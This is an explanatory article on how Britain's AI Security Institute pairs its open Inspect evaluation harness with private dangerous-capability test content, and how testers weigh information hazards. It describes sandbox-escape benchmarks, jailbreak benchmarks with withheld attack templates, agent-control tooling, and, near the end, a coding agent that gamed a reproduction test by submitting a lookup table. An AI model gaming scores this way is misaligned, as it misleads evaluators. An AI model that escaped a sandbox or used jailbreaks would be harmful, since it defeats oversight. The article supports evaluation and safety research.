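# Open evaluation software with private test content in government AI testing

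## The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test in which a tester gives an AI model an input, usually a question or task, and applies a rule to the output. AI companies evaluate their own models, and governments now test models too. In Britain, this is done by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Some of its evaluations are dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as through a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

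AISI publishes its testing software for anyone to download, but much of the dangerous-capability material that the software runs stays private. Testers say they hold it back because the material may itself be dangerous, it may leak into developers' training data, and developers may tune their models to it. This arrangement relies on separating a test's software from its material. Following a single question through a test is the easiest way to see how far the two can be separated.

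### One item, from file to score

An item is one question or task in a test. For example, a model might have to choose a cupboard in a school laboratory for an opened tub of sodium hydroxide pellets, which absorb water from the air. The model has to read a file that lists the humidity and contents of each of the laboratory's four cupboards. The correct answer is cupboard C, because it is the only dry one that holds no acids.

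The evaluation harness is the software that gives test items to a model, runs the model's tools, scores the answers and records the run. It is different from an "agent harness" or scaffold, which is the code that lets a model take actions over many turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the scaffold as part of what the evaluation harness tests.

AISI's harness is Inspect, an open-source software library that it released in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as a way for companies, academics and governments to assess particular capabilities of a model and produce a score. AISI now develops it with Meridian Labs and, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations to run on it.

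For Inspect, the cupboard item is one record in a data file:

```json
{
  "id": "storage-017",
  "input": "stockroom.csv lists four cupboards. Which one should hold an opened tub of sodium hydroxide pellets, and why?",
  "target": "Cupboard C. The answer should say that the pellets absorb moisture from the air.",
  "files": {"stockroom.csv": "stockroom.csv"}
}
```

A dataset is a file of test items. An item can have several fields, but only `input` is required, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Datasets* explains. The `target` field holds either the literal right answer or guidance for a grader, and `files` lists what the harness should copy into the model's working environment.

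When the run starts, the harness reads the record and builds a prompt, which usually contains more than the `input` text. A tester might add an opening sentence telling the model that it is an experienced laboratory technician, and a list of the tools it may use. These additions come from the solver rather than the item. "Solver" is Inspect's term for the procedure that turns an input into an answer, which can be a single call to the model or a long loop of actions.

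The harness then sends the prompt to the model, either over the internet to the developer's servers or to a copy running on the tester's own machines. The model cannot yet see `stockroom.csv`, so it replies with a request to run a command that prints the file. The harness runs that command in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model's actions can reach. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and passes commands in at the model's request. The output goes back to the model as a new message. The exchange continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on messages, time or cost.

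Next, the harness's scorer decides whether the answer is right. The crudest kind checks whether the target text appears anywhere in the answer, ignoring capitals by default. If the target here were just "C", that scorer would pass every answer containing the word "cupboard", including wrong ones. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem by making the model pick a letter. For open answers, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* also describes grading by a second model.

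In model grading, Inspect fills a template with the question, the submitted answer and the criterion from the item's `target` field. The grader reasons about the answer and ends with C for correct or I for incorrect, and the harness extracts that final verdict. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* describes two defaults that matter when comparing scores. Graders run with their provider's default settings unless the tester changes them, so the same borderline answer can pass in one run and fail in another. If the tester names no grader, Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers.

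Finally, the harness combines the verdicts, usually into an accuracy figure, and writes a log. For the cupboard item, the log records the question, the model's output, the target and the score. A model's output can vary from one run to the next, so testers often run the same item several times, and the log records every attempt.

### What counts as test content

Test content consists of the questions, answer keys, grading rubrics, simulated environments and related files that the harness runs. It also includes elicitation recipes, which set out the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A run also produces transcripts and item-level results, which contain much of the original material. The table uses the cupboard item to show where each kind of material is found in Inspect.

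| Kind of content | In the cupboard item | Where it sits | Can a tester swap it and leave the harness alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The text about the tub and the cupboards | Dataset, `input` field | Yes, by loading another file |
| Answer key | "Cupboard C" | Dataset, `target` field | Yes, by loading another file |
| Rubric (the criteria for awarding marks) | The demand that the answer mention moisture | Dataset, or the grader's template | Yes, though a rubric in the template means a change to the task code |
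| Simulated environment | The sandbox holding `stockroom.csv` | Item files, setup script, container configuration | Yes, if the harness supports that type of sandbox |
| Elicitation recipe | The technician prompt and the command-line tool | Solver | Yes, by naming another solver when starting the run |
| Transcript | The model's command, the file's contents, the final answer | Log | Each run writes a new one; testers can score an old one again |
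| Item-level result | "storage-017: correct" | Log | Each run writes a new one |

A rubric can be stored in the dataset or in the task, the short piece of code that joins a dataset, a solver and a scorer. When every item has its own criterion, the criteria are in the dataset, so a tester who withholds the dataset also withholds the rubric. Other tests apply one criterion to every item. A test for flattery, for example, might ask the grader each time whether the model gave in to a user's false belief. The author writes that criterion into the grader's template, which is part of the task, so a tester who published the task file and withheld only the dataset would be publishing the rubric.

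The simulated environment can make up most of a test. In a cyber test, for example, the model may face several machines, one of them acting as the victim. In Inspect, each item can have its own container configuration (the instructions for building such a machine), its own files and a script to run before the model starts. Inspect can also load agent tests from a folder and select among them by name, variant or sandbox type, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Dataset Processing* shows. A tester with sensitive environments can build the machines in advance and run them on a computer with no network connection.

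Replacing an environment also replaces its security settings. When a tester supplies no network configuration for Docker, a common container system, Inspect generates one that cuts the sandbox off from the network. A tester's own configuration completely replaces the generated one, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* therefore advises testers to restore the restriction themselves unless the test needs a network.

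An elicitation recipe is mostly code and prompts, but it counts as content because it can change the score even when the item, model and harness stay the same. One common setting is the number of attempts a model gets before the harness marks an item as failed. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving an item on each attempt, and suppose for simplicity that its attempts are independent. With three attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If the tester instead requires three successes in a row, its chance of passing falls to 0.75³, or about 42%.

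The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union share testing methods, devotes a section of *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to elicitation. Too little elicitation understates what a model can do, while elicitation that fits the test too closely can also give a wrong estimate. The Network asks evaluators to keep scoring the same across models but lets prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of choices about which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score. Publishing a harness does not disclose all these choices, so two laboratories could run Inspect on the same items and report different scores without either misreporting its results.

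### Changing only the dataset path

In Inspect, the test code refers to the private content only by a file path. The simplified code below defines a test and runs it twice, once on public items and once on private ones. To keep the code short, it uses question-and-answer items and no sandbox.

```python
# lab_storage.py: this file can be public
@task
def lab_storage(items="public_items.jsonl"):
    return Task(
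        dataset = json_dataset(items),
        solver  = generate(),
        scorer  = model_graded_qa()
    )
```

```bash
# public run
inspect eval lab_storage.py --model MODEL --model-role grader=GRADER \
    -T items="public_items.jsonl"

# private run
inspect eval lab_storage.py --model MODEL --model-role grader=GRADER \
    -T items="s3://restricted-store/private_items.jsonl"
```

The two commands differ only in their last line. The first path points to a file stored beside the code. The second points to online storage that the owner can restrict access to, so that the harness needs the owner's credentials to read it. An outsider could study the code, run the public version and learn that a private file exists without seeing any of its questions.

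The author of the test does have to plan for this. Inspect has command-line options for changing the model, the solver and many limits, but none that directly replaces the dataset. In the code above, the path is a parameter, `items`, which the `-T` option can set. If someone else wrote the test and hard-coded the path, a tester can load the test in a few lines of new code and use a function described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* to replace its dataset. Neither method requires changing the harness.

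A whole test can also be distributed separately, as a software package containing a task, its scorer and its tools, which a user installs next to Inspect. AISI set up a public collection of these packages, *Inspect Evals*, with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The tests all run on the same harness and range from grade-school word problems to 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Software and test content can also become separated unintentionally. The collection still lists a test of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, with a note that the dataset is offline after a copyright complaint.

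A private set, or held-out set, is a set of items that testers never publish. The Network recommends keeping a test's questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination, which is when a model's score is inflated because the model was previously exposed to material from the test. For the cupboard item, a tester could publish the question and withhold only the target. Withholding only the targets would help little in a dangerous-capability test whose questions are themselves sensitive.

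The separation between the software and the test content ends once the harness writes its log. An Inspect log stores each item's input, target and output together, so a tester who publishes a full log of a private run publishes the private test set. Even the condensed summaries that Inspect can produce include the question and the target. Inspect can also read only a log's header, which leaves out the individual items and keeps the run's settings and overall scores, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*. In the default file format, the header also keeps the combined scores from items that the tester ran more than once.

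## What government testers publish and what they keep private

In February 2024, three months after its launch, AISI published *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, which described how it tests AI models and how much of that work it would disclose. The institute said it kept details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It would publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

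AISI did not say who might manipulate what. The obvious candidates are the developers whose models it tests, since a company that understood a test could prepare a model for it. Nor did AISI say what it counted as methodology, which could mean the questions, the grading, the elicitation or the harness. In the same document, AISI named four kinds of test: automated question sets, probing by experts, studies of people working with and without AI help, and tests of AI agents. It also reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, but it did not include any of the questions.

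### What AISI has opened since

Three months later, in May 2024, AISI released its test harness, Inspect, as open software, although its dated list of posts puts the announcement at 21 April. On 20 May AISI (2024) reported how leading models had done on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions written by experts. It recorded whether a model complied with harmful requests, answered correctly and completed its tasks. An AI model did some of the grading, and where necessary AISI compared its marks with those of human graders on a subset of items. By late spring 2024 AISI was already doing what it does now, publishing its software and selected results while keeping its questions private.

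In September 2024 two AISI researchers, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, published much of the method behind the question sets in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. The paper describes writing open-ended questions with detailed marking guidance, then having people or AI systems attempt them over two or three rounds to expose ambiguities. A model typically answers each question five times, and AISI averages the grades. For each new AI system, human experts also mark 50 answers per question set to check the automated grader. The paper reports that agreement between the experts and the grader usually has a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

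The post also includes an example of the grader's template, in which AISI redacted the two worked examples of marking. Anyone could copy the marking procedure without learning any of AISI's questions.

All of this is methodology in the ordinary sense, which AISI had said in February it would keep confidential. By October it was describing its position more narrowly. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that AISI still had to work out with companies how much to share, so that they could trust its results "without revealing our full testing methodology". The word "full" allows for posts like the one by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen. AISI's 2024 posts leave out the questions themselves, the marking guidance for each one, and the final prompts and settings that the institute used on a particular model.

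In November 2024 AISI added test content to the open software. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* presented dozens of tests that anyone could run on Inspect with a single command, including most of the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that model developers commonly report. Other researchers had already published most of this content, and contributors adapted it to run on Inspect. The collection's growth to more than 200 evaluations therefore doesn't show how much AISI has released of its own dangerous-capability material.

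Allaire, who created Inspect, also reported that more than 50 contributors had added to its code by then, including other safety institutes and frontier AI companies. Companies of the kind AISI tests were therefore helping to write its testing software. This is not a problem if AISI protects its tests by keeping the questions, rather than the software, secret.

AISI's later open releases are also mostly tools. They include Inspect Cyber, a framework for building cyber tests; ControlArena, a library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI agents; and Inspect Scout, which helps testers analyse transcripts. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems that surround the harness. Its five parts cover writing evaluations, isolating them, connecting to the companies that supply models, giving researchers a place to work, and running very large open-weight models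 (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The Playbook links to open code where it exists and only describes the rest. AISI said in its announcement that it was opening its methods and infrastructure "where we can", but did not list what it held back or explain why.

Results came out more slowly than software. In December 2025, after testing more than 30 models over two years, AISI acknowledged that it had mainly shared its findings within government and with AI companies. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* marked a change, though AISI released only a selection of aggregated results. For example, models' success rate on cyber tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. In 2026, AISI also published findings on individual models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

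### Sharing between national institutes

Some of AISI's published results are joint work with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. According to AISI's list of posts, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published both evaluations in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found trailed those of the leading closed American models. Both institutes have to accept the terms of a joint report, so it is weak evidence of what CAISI would publish by itself.

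AISI's short summary of the April 2024 agreement behind this partnership mentions joint testing, shared research, shared access to models and staff exchanges, but not shared test questions. Its summary of a May 2026 agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute, which covers best practice in evaluation and research findings, does not mention them either. Institutes may still share private test questions, which they would have little reason to announce.

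Allaire reported that safety institutes other than AISI had contributed code to Inspect by November 2024. By June 2026, AISI said, other government institutions had adopted Inspect and its sandboxing toolkit for their own evaluations, though it did not name them. Adopting Inspect gives an institute a common way to run tests and record scores, but the institute still has to write or obtain its own dangerous-capability questions.

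### Five degrees of release

"Public" and "private" each cover several arrangements. In the most open one, anyone can download every item with its answer. WMDP, which is included in Inspect Evals and uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, is public in this sense. It has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, according to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one of the company's coding models.

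A test's owner can also gate it, giving the items only to people the owner approves. Other owners publish part of a test and keep the rest private, or describe the test and show a sample. In the most closed arrangement, the owner discloses only that a test exists or how models scored on it. The table lists some tests from most open to most closed.

| Degree of release | What an outsider gets | Test | Published counts |
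|---|---|---|---|
| Fully public | Every item and answer | WMDP, biology and chemistry parts | 1,681 public |
| Gated | A description; approved users get the items | Virology Capabilities Test | 279 in the July 2026 version |
| Part public | Some of the items | AgentHarm | 308 public, 132 private |
| Part public | Some of the items | SandboxEscapeBench | 18 public; size of private set not stated |
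| Described with a sample | The method and one example | AISI's Long-Form Tasks | 1 discussed, out of "a handful" |
| Existence or results only | Subject, scores, sometimes size | AISI's chemistry and biology questions | Over 600 private in May 2024 |

The counts are hard to compare across rows because a human expert might need several hours for one Long-Form Task and a few minutes for an ordinary question.

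### Benchmarks with a private remainder

AgentHarm measures whether an AI agent will carry out openly malicious requests, such as fraud or harassment, and whether it does so competently. AISI built it with the security company Gray Swan AI and released it in October 2024. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) describes 110 base tasks across 11 kinds of harm. Each task has four versions, since the request is either detailed or open-ended and comes with or without a hint about which tool to use first. Of the 440 resulting items, 44 are for tuning, 264 form the public test and 132 stay private.

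AgentHarm's tasks are openly malicious, but its fake tools make them less risky to publish. When an agent sends an email or searches the web, a short function returns a prepared reply and nothing happens outside the test. The tasks contain no real people's names or addresses. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe them as relatively easy and say that completing them is not in itself a dangerous end-to-end capability. They therefore published the scoring code along with the requests.

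They withheld the other 30% because of concerns about contamination. They plan to use the private items on future models, and to check whether exposure to the public items has begun to affect scores. They did not expect memorised items to help a model much, because the scoring looks for a series of correct actions rather than one answer. The private set is a precaution, and it is fairly small. If the four versions of each task stayed together, its 132 items amount to 33 separate tasks, against 66 in the public test. If a model passes about half the tasks in each part, and each task counts as one pass-or-fail trial, the two scores could differ by about 21 percentage points by chance alone at the usual 95% level, so only severe contamination would show up clearly.

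Accounts also differ on the size of the public part. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), a paper on the safety of agents' tool use, reports that AgentHarm has 176 cases from 44 scenarios in 8 categories. The original public test appears to have had 66 scenarios. The lower figure may come from a later version of the dataset, so two papers that report AgentHarm scores may not have used the same items.

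AISI divided public from private content differently for SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests released in March 2026 to measure whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes. It limited the public release to scenarios based on known classes of vulnerability and kept a private test set for its own evaluations. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* attributes the decision to "security and evaluation integrity reasons". Security here presumably refers to the risk of misuse, and integrity to whether scores remain valid. Andriushchenko and colleagues had given only the integrity reason for their private items.

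The way an owner divides a test affects what a comparison of public and private scores can show. AgentHarm's creators divided one pool of items by percentage into public and private sets, so a model that does much better on the public items may have seen them before. SandboxEscapeBench's public scenarios were chosen for their content, so the private ones may be harder or different in kind, and a gap between the two scores would not by itself suggest contamination.

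### Samples and scores without the test

AISI's Long-Form Tasks test whether a model can plan a demanding laboratory job for someone else. AISI published the method in December 2024 with one example task. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked models how to make a petunia resist a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. An AI grader works through a rubric with scores from 0 to 10 and stops at the first level whose requirements the answer does not meet. AISI treats an answer that scores 5 or more as feasible.

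Pencharz and colleagues explain what the lowest levels of the petunia rubric require. An answer must identify the enzyme that the pesticide disables and place the new gene in the chloroplast, a part of the plant cell with its own DNA. Petunias inherit this DNA from the mother plant, so the gene does not spread through pollen. They do not include the whole rubric in their post. They name two other tasks only by topic and write that AISI had developed "a handful" in all.

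Even one sample lets a reader see where the test can go wrong. The grader judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible. Human experts marked a small number of the answers that the grader had passed, from the range of models tested, and lowered the scores of more than 70%. A common reason was that the answer relied on a generic vector, the DNA that carries the new gene into the cell, while the rubric required a named one. Pencharz and colleagues themselves ask whether that requirement affects an experiment's chance of success.

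Because the post explains the disputed criterion, a reader who knows some biology can form a view on whether the grader was too lenient or the rubric too strict. That would not be possible if AISI had published only the two percentages. But the petunia task is a poor guide to the grader's errors on other tasks, because each task needs its own rubric, and Pencharz and colleagues found that little of the work of refining one carries over to the next.

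AISI has published scores and human comparisons for its chemistry and biology question sets, but none of the questions. The December 2025 post on the Trends Report describes two privately developed sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, which cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. The post charts models' scores over time against those of people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, but does not give the number of questions in either set.

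Even these figures are hard for outsiders to interpret. The post's text gives an average score of 40–50% for biology PhD holders on Biology QA, while the chart's caption gives an expert baseline of 38%. The two figures may describe different groups of people or different versions of the question set, but readers cannot tell which without the questions or the item-level results. A model that scores between 38% and 50% would beat the experts by one figure but might not by the other.

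### Private tests that developers hold

Companies that build AI models also keep dangerous-capability tests private. In its 2026 assessment, Meta sorted its biology tests into three groups. The first contains public tests such as WMDP, and the second contains private tests of dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. The third, which Meta calls "private high risk", contains tests that correspond directly to work on harmful biological agents or on organisms Meta chose as stand-ins for them.

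Meta developed two of the high-risk tests with a consultancy, Frontier Design Group, and outside experts. The Meta BioKnowledge Proxy has 300 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge. The Meta BioProtocol Proxy has 400 questions based on 60 detailed laboratory procedures for 15 low-risk organisms. Meta's report explains how the experts built both tests and gives the scores of four models on each.

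Meta put the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot virology experiments, in its private dual-use group. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety developed the test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the tests with public descriptions, which usually come with example questions that people can analyse. Readers can therefore learn what the test measures and how it works without access to the full set.

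Model developers can get much more access. Meta ran 101 text-only questions from the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running all 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version and leaving out 172 that require images. It notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Beam's developers also ran 100 questions from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is also from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety and is in Meta's high-risk group. Meta's labels therefore describe how sensitive a test's content is, and several companies can still have a test labeled "private high risk".

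Sharing of this kind does not address the concern that AISI raised in February 2024, because a developer that has a test's questions can prepare a model for them even if the public cannot read them. Gating does limit how many people see the material. Meta kept even the BioProtocol Proxy private when it tested its own model, although it had no outside developer to hide the questions from and the procedures behind the test concern low-risk organisms.

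## Information hazards in test material

AISI kept some SandboxEscapeBench scenarios private partly for security reasons, and Meta sorted its biology tests by how sensitive they were. Both decisions reflect a worry that somebody could use what they read in a test to do harm. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the usual term for this worry, "information hazard," which it defines as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. A model's wrong answer about a weapon is therefore not an information hazard, but the answer key that corrects it may be.

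### Which hazards apply to tests

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by how the information passes between people, and four of his types appear in tests. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a bomb's blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which is enough for a capable person to start working without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact or idea that is already public, because people who want to do harm have many options to search through and a pointer shortens the search. A template hazard comes from showing a pattern that others can copy, as a bad role model does.

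| Test content | What a reader could take from it | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which problem an expert thought worth asking about | Attention, sometimes idea |
| Answer key or rubric | The correct detail, checked by an expert | Data |
| Attack environment | A working target with a known way in | Data if the flaw is unpublished, otherwise template |
| List of what models get wrong | Which model to use, and for what | Attention |

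Biologists faced this problem well before AI testers did. Gregory Lewis and colleagues argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) that information, more than physical material, was becoming the main security concern in biology. They discuss a newly found botulinum toxin whose discoverers reported it without publishing its genetic sequence. They advise researchers to judge the hazard before starting the work, to consider how much the information would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and to release it in the way that gives malicious people the least advantage. A test author following this advice would decide which questions to keep private before anyone writes them.

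### The argument for withholding

Testers seldom set out their reasons in full. The argument needs five claims:

1. The material contains harmful knowledge or points to it.
2. Publication would give that knowledge to people who lack it.
3. Missing information is what stops those people from doing harm.
4. The harm would outweigh what science gains from publication.
5. Nobody can undo publication.

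A claim that test material is hazardous can be true of only part of a test, so a tester who withholds a whole test because of its answer key may also withhold much harmless material.

### What a reader could learn

A test question may reveal very little without its answer. Someone who reads only the question in the cupboard item learns just that a tester cares where sodium hydroxide is stored. A similar hint in a dangerous-capability test could be more useful, because it shows which step of a harmful process an expert considers difficult. Multiple-choice questions reveal more than open ones, since even without the answer key they narrow the possible answers to a handful.

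An answer key contains the hazardous knowledge itself, and a detailed rubric can be even more useful to a malicious reader. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) measures how much technical detail AI systems reveal when people ask for help with harmful biology. For each of its 24 scenarios, it defines five "critical details", facts that would make an answer more specific or more usable as a procedure. The list helps graders, but a malicious reader could also use it to learn which five facts to look for in the literature.

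Some testers leave out the answer key for this reason. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, describe a pilot that used 1,010 questions about bacterial threats and no answer key. They argue that this makes it less hazardous to name real high-risk bacteria in the questions. Marking took much more work, because 15 experts each rated roughly 200 to 400 question-and-response pairs. One scale measured how much a response would endanger the public if it were published. The pilot's most sensitive material was therefore probably the model's responses, which did not exist until the test had run.

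An attack environment can be harmless even when the request is malicious, as with AgentHarm's fake tools, but it can also be the most dangerous part of a test. If a simulated machine contained a flaw in widely used software that the software's maker did not know about, anyone who studied the machine could find the flaw and use it to attack real ones. AISI reduced that risk in SandboxEscapeBench by limiting the public scenarios to known classes of vulnerability.

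A list of what models get wrong can show which model gives dangerous help and on which subjects, even though the list contains no biology or attack code. Ackerman and colleagues tested an open-source model that refused few requests and withheld its name because publicising its performance could itself be an information hazard.

### Whether the reader needed the test to learn it

Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard partly answers the fair objection that a test can't reveal anything new if its questions draw on published science. The facts may be public, but the expert's choice of which facts matter, and the expert's judgement that a particular version is correct, may not be.

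Existing AI models weaken that reply, because they also select and explain information. Zhu and colleagues gave 480 prompts to each of five commercial systems. Between 9.2% and 64.0% of each system's responses contained relevant technical details, but fewer than 6% of any system's responses contained complete procedures. The study did not determine whether the details were correct or would work in practice. Someone relying on a model would have to check this, and an answer key would spare them that work.

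The amount of public information also varies by subject. Ackerman and colleagues write that there is generally less public information about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory bacterium, but a lot about the history of the pathogen's use as a weapon. A blanket rule that biology questions are safe or unsafe to publish would not account for these differences.

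The objection applies most strongly to withholding lists of model errors. Anyone with access to a model and some suitable questions can find out where it fails. A published list only saves them time and money, unless the questions needed to expose the failures are themselves private.

### Whether information is the obstacle

People who want to cause mass harm also need materials, money, equipment and practical skill. If the lack of one of these is what stops them, a published answer changes little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the studies then available on this point as nascent, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency.

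How hazardous a leaked test answer is depends largely on who reads it. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers at first divided AI's risks into two groups, with language models making dual-use knowledge easier for novices to reach and specialised biological models extending what experts could do. An answer to one hard laboratory question is of little use to a novice who cannot carry out the steps around it, and an expert may already know it. It would most help someone who has enough training to use it but is stuck at that step.

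Computer attacks need fewer physical resources than biological ones. An attacker with a computer and an internet connection may lack only knowledge of a flaw and the skill to exploit it, and a realistic attack environment could supply some of both. It is therefore easier to justify withholding an environment with an unpublished flaw than withholding a biology question without its answer.

### Weighing harm against science when release is permanent

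Publishing test material lets outsiders find ambiguous questions, wrong answers and unfair rubrics, as the petunia task showed. Testers have to weigh those gains against a harm that is usually unlikely but could be very large. They also have to consider that publication can't be undone, whereas withheld material can still be published later.

Suppose, for illustration, that publishing test material would bring a scientific benefit of 10 but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 80. Publishing now has an expected value of 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2, which is better than never publishing. Suppose the tester could instead wait a year, learn whether the material is harmful, and publish only if it is not. The delay would reduce the benefit to 7, but the expected value would be 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so waiting is better. If nobody reviews the decision after the year, however, the material stays unpublished and the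 value is zero, which is worse than publishing at the start.

Publishing an answer key may cause harm for as long as its answers remain true. A software flaw, by contrast, becomes less useful to attackers as people install updates. Lists of model errors also go out of date when a developer fixes or withdraws the model, but people can keep running old copies of open-weight models.

### How four groups decided what to release

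Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues designed WMDP (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) as a test of hazardous knowledge that anyone could download. They wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and experts filtered out sensitive material before release. Because the questions and answers are all public, WMDP's safety depends entirely on that filtering.

WMDP is also an example of a common argument against private tests, that harmless stand-ins can do the same job. Ackerman and colleagues doubt this because models learn from what has been written about a pathogen, and the literature on weapons agents differs from the literature on their harmless substitutes. They warn that a model may be no less capable with the dangerous agent. They also made a version of their test that replaces each bacterium's name with a placeholder. A test's owner could publish the questions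 in this form and give the real names only to approved testers. The placeholder offers little protection, though, when the question itself points to a harmful method.

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, gave an unusually full account of its reasoning in October 2026. Its benchmark covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something it would normally refuse. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat each decision to publish as irreversible. They judge material by its worst realistic harm instead of the harm it would typically do. For each category of harmful content, they consider:

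- how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be;
- whether the content has a lawful purpose;
- whether attackers lack information or material resources;
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

Two categories received the closest scrutiny. In the weapons category, the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. Maple and colleagues expect never to publish more detailed results for this category than an average across all the models. Child sexual exploitation is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to this abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results in future.

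Maple and colleagues have not yet published individual models' results by category because results this sensitive need margins of error. The benchmark has only 24 starting prompts per category, and its automated grader makes more mistakes than MLCommons considers acceptable. Maple and colleagues did publish each model's overall grade, the scoring rubric and the grader's measured error rates. Withholding the category results was partly a decision about accuracy, since a wrong result about a named model is hard to take back.

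Zhu and colleagues plan to publish the rubric, the code, the overall results and sanitised descriptions of all 24 BioDisclose scenarios. Researchers who want the unredacted high-risk prompts would have to explain their purpose and how they would store the data, and might receive only the subset they need. Among model responses, refusals and general discussion can usually be released after screening, detailed responses may need redaction, and complete procedures stay out of unrestricted release.

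The three most recent groups made different choices about naming models. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they tested. MLCommons named its models but withheld their results in each category. Zhu and colleagues named all five systems and reported each one's rate of detailed disclosure in six subject areas, based on four scenarios per area. These rates have no margins of error, so they would not meet the MLCommons condition. People looking for a poorly protected model learn the most from BioDisclose, as do developers and customers trying to avoid one.

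### Elicitation methods

An elicitation recipe can be hazardous even if it contains no dangerous science. In a dangerous-capability test, it is meant to bring out the most dangerous help the model can give, and anyone with access to the same model could reuse it.

Some elicitation advice is too general to be worth hiding. In 2026 AISI reported that testers need to let recent models process a lot of text to see what they can do in cyber tasks, and that raising the limits on a model's computing power changes its measured capability. Attackers could use the same advice, but using more computing power on a hard task is already a well-known approach.

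Methods for getting past a model's refusals are much more sensitive. MLCommons withheld its attack prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed configurations, and did not identify the specific attacks it used. A reusable template works on requests that the tester never made, so publishing one could help with far more than the test's subject. Maple and colleagues consider the risk greatest when an attack transfers between models, works at scale, or applies to open-weight models that nobody can fix centrally.

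Zhu and colleagues plan to release their prompt templates with placeholders in place of the sensitive biology. This removes the data hazard but leaves the reusable pattern, which MLCommons protects.

When testers keep their elicitation methods private, outsiders cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to bring out its abilities. AISI's stated worry about manipulation may apply to its unpublished prompts and settings even if they would not help anyone cause harm.

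### Rebuilding what an owner withholds

Secrecy protects test material only if outsiders can't recreate it from public descriptions. AISI and SecureBio studied a related problem with biological AI tools, whose developers sometimes publish a paper but keep the software private. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) to rebuild selected functions of three biological AI tools. Two were public tools for designing proteins, and the third was a closed-source tool for designing molecules, which they did not name because of commercial sensitivity.

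The agents had no internet access. They got the tool's abstract or its whole paper, the training data, and 12 hours on one graphics processor. Muthupandiyan and colleagues then scored each copy on one main measure and compared it with the original.

All four agents averaged between 99.2% and 101.6% of the closed-source tool's published score. The average attempt cost about $13. On ProteinMPNN, a public tool that designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, the agents averaged 84.5% of the original's score when working from the abstract and 92.2% when working from the full paper. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One scored highly on it by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not count as a reproduction.

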